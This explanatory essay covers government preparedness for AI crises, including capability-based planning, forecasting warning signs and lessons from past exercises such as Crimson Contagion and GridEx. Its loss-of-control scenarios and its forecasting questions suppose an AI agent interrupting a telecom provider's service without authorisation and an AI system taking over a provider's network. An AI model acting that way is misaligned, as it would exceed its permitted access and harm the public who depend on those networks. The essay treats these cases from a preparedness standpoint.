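Some risk registers leave out risks like this. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those below a minimum likelihood. It also treats AI mainly as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, rather than as a possible sudden crisis.

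#### Finding the missing capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with what a government must be able to do, without first ranking crises by likelihood. They collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. This makes it harder to fill the list with variations of one familiar scenario.

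For each capability, raters then judge whether a scenario requires it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. It could use a "no-regret" rule and favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects, or it could be more cautious and accept only those whose downsides are limited to the money and effort they require.

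In this case the missing capability is a way to reach cloud companies when ordinary networks are down. It would probably do well under both rules because it would also help after an earthquake or a conventional cyberattack. Built-in shutdown switches might do well under the first rule but not the second, since a government or an attacker could misuse them.

The method is still at an early stage. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and considers the results tentative. Under most ranking rules, the top capabilities involved mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so fixing one gap might achieve little while the others remain. A full assessment would cover 1,820 combinations of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. With up to five ratings for each combination, one person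 would have to make up to 9,100 judgements.

Scenarios still need to be weighted even when their likelihoods are left out, because counting them equally favors whichever type is most common in the library. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 American planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. If most AI exercises begin with an attack on networks, backup communications will look essential partly because so many scenarios start that way.

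Exercises can in turn inform the ratings. When no government has tried something, a rater can only guess whether officials could improvise it. If three groups of officials fail to improvise it in an exercise, the rater has at least some evidence that officials would fail in practice.

#### Warning signs and questions for forecasters

The agency also needs to know whether the danger is getting closer. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argue for combining scenarios with forecasts. Scenarios describe distant futures that matter but don't say how likely they are, while forecasters do best on narrow questions about the near future. The two can meet in a cluster of short-term questions whose answers indicate which future is approaching. For this failure, the agency could ask:

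- Will the national cyber agency report by 31 December 2027 that an AI agent, acting without authorisation, interrupted a phone or internet provider's service?
- Will a published test show by the same date that an AI system can take over a realistic copy of a provider's network without human help?
- Will the agency reach the ten largest cloud companies over a backup network in an unannounced test by 30 June 2027?

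The first two concern the threat, and the last concerns the agency's own progress. A useful warning sign has to be much more common in futures that lead to the crisis than in those that don't. Suppose forecasters put the chance of such a crisis by 2030 at 2%. They expect an interruption like the one in the first question in 40% of the futures that lead to the crisis and in 5% of the others. If it happens, the probability becomes

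(0.40 × 0.02) / (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 14%

If the deadline passes without the sign appearing, the probability falls to about 1.3%. An event that was equally common in both kinds of future would leave the probability at 2%, even if it made alarming headlines. The agency should decide in advance what it will do if the sign appears, such as testing the backup network every month instead of every year.

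#### Changing the plan and running it again

The agency can make cheap improvements before any warning sign appears. It could buy satellite phones, print its contact lists and agree with the companies on what they will do if they can't reach the agency. Someone has to be responsible for this work, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no British body has clear responsibility for working out which capabilities the government needs for AI crises across departments. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance.

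Suppose the new plan has companies isolate their data centres automatically after an hour without contact. An attacker could then cut the phones to shut the data centres down. The repeat exercise should include a team free to try this.

When repeating the game, the organiser should use new players and not tell them that the networks will fail. Before play, the organiser sets a standard, for example that eight of ten companies must receive a genuine instruction within two hours. A practical drill is still necessary, because players can assume that a satellite phone works when the real one may have a flat battery.

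### Finding a failure and fixing it

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. A draft report from October 2019, which the New York Times published in March 2020, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, uncertainty about how states should request supplies, and shortages of protective equipment and ventilators.

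All of these problems recurred in the response to COVID-19. FEMA took over leadership of the federal response from the health department in March 2020, and states bid against each other for masks and ventilators. The exercise had found real failures, though some weren't new. The national stockpile of masks, for example, had been low since the 2009 influenza pandemic.

The draft report came out less than three months before China reported the first cases, which was too little time to rebuild a supply chain. Britain had more time after Exercise Cygnus, its own pandemic exercise in October 2016, but the National Audit Office found that by June 2020 the government had fully addressed only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons.

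Acting on every lesson might still not have been enough. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. This is a reason to test a fix in a different scenario as well as in the one that revealed the problem.

Repeated exercises can lead to changes, though they don't guarantee improvement. GridEx, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation has run every two years since 2011, simulates cyber and physical attacks on the power grid. Participation grew from about 75 organisations in 2011 to more than 500 in 2019. The 2015 exercise led electricity companies to set up a programme to lend each other specialists after a cyberattack.

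That is good evidence that the exercises led to action, but weak evidence that the industry now responds better. The scenarios and participants change each time, and the public reports mainly describe lessons and recommendations rather than giving a common score. To measure improvement, the organisers could include one identical task in every exercise, such as re-establishing contact between control rooms after the phones fail, and publish how long it takes. They would also need to compare experienced companies with similar newcomers, because the best-prepared companies may be the most likely to come back.

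Software can make such comparisons easier. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 teams whose actions and emails the exercise platform recorded automatically. Each team had up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious address. Given one completed milestone and one missed one, a model that used both the emails and the activity logs would pick out the completed one about 80% of the time.

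Thirteen of the teams were Czech students who played four exercises during one course, but Borchers and colleagues were trying to explain which teams succeeded, not whether teams improved with practice. Even if their scores rose from the first exercise to the fourth, the cause could have been the lessons in between or an easier scenario. A series of AI exercises could separate the effect of practice from these other causes by randomly choosing which teams practise first, then giving all the teams the same unfamiliar crisis.
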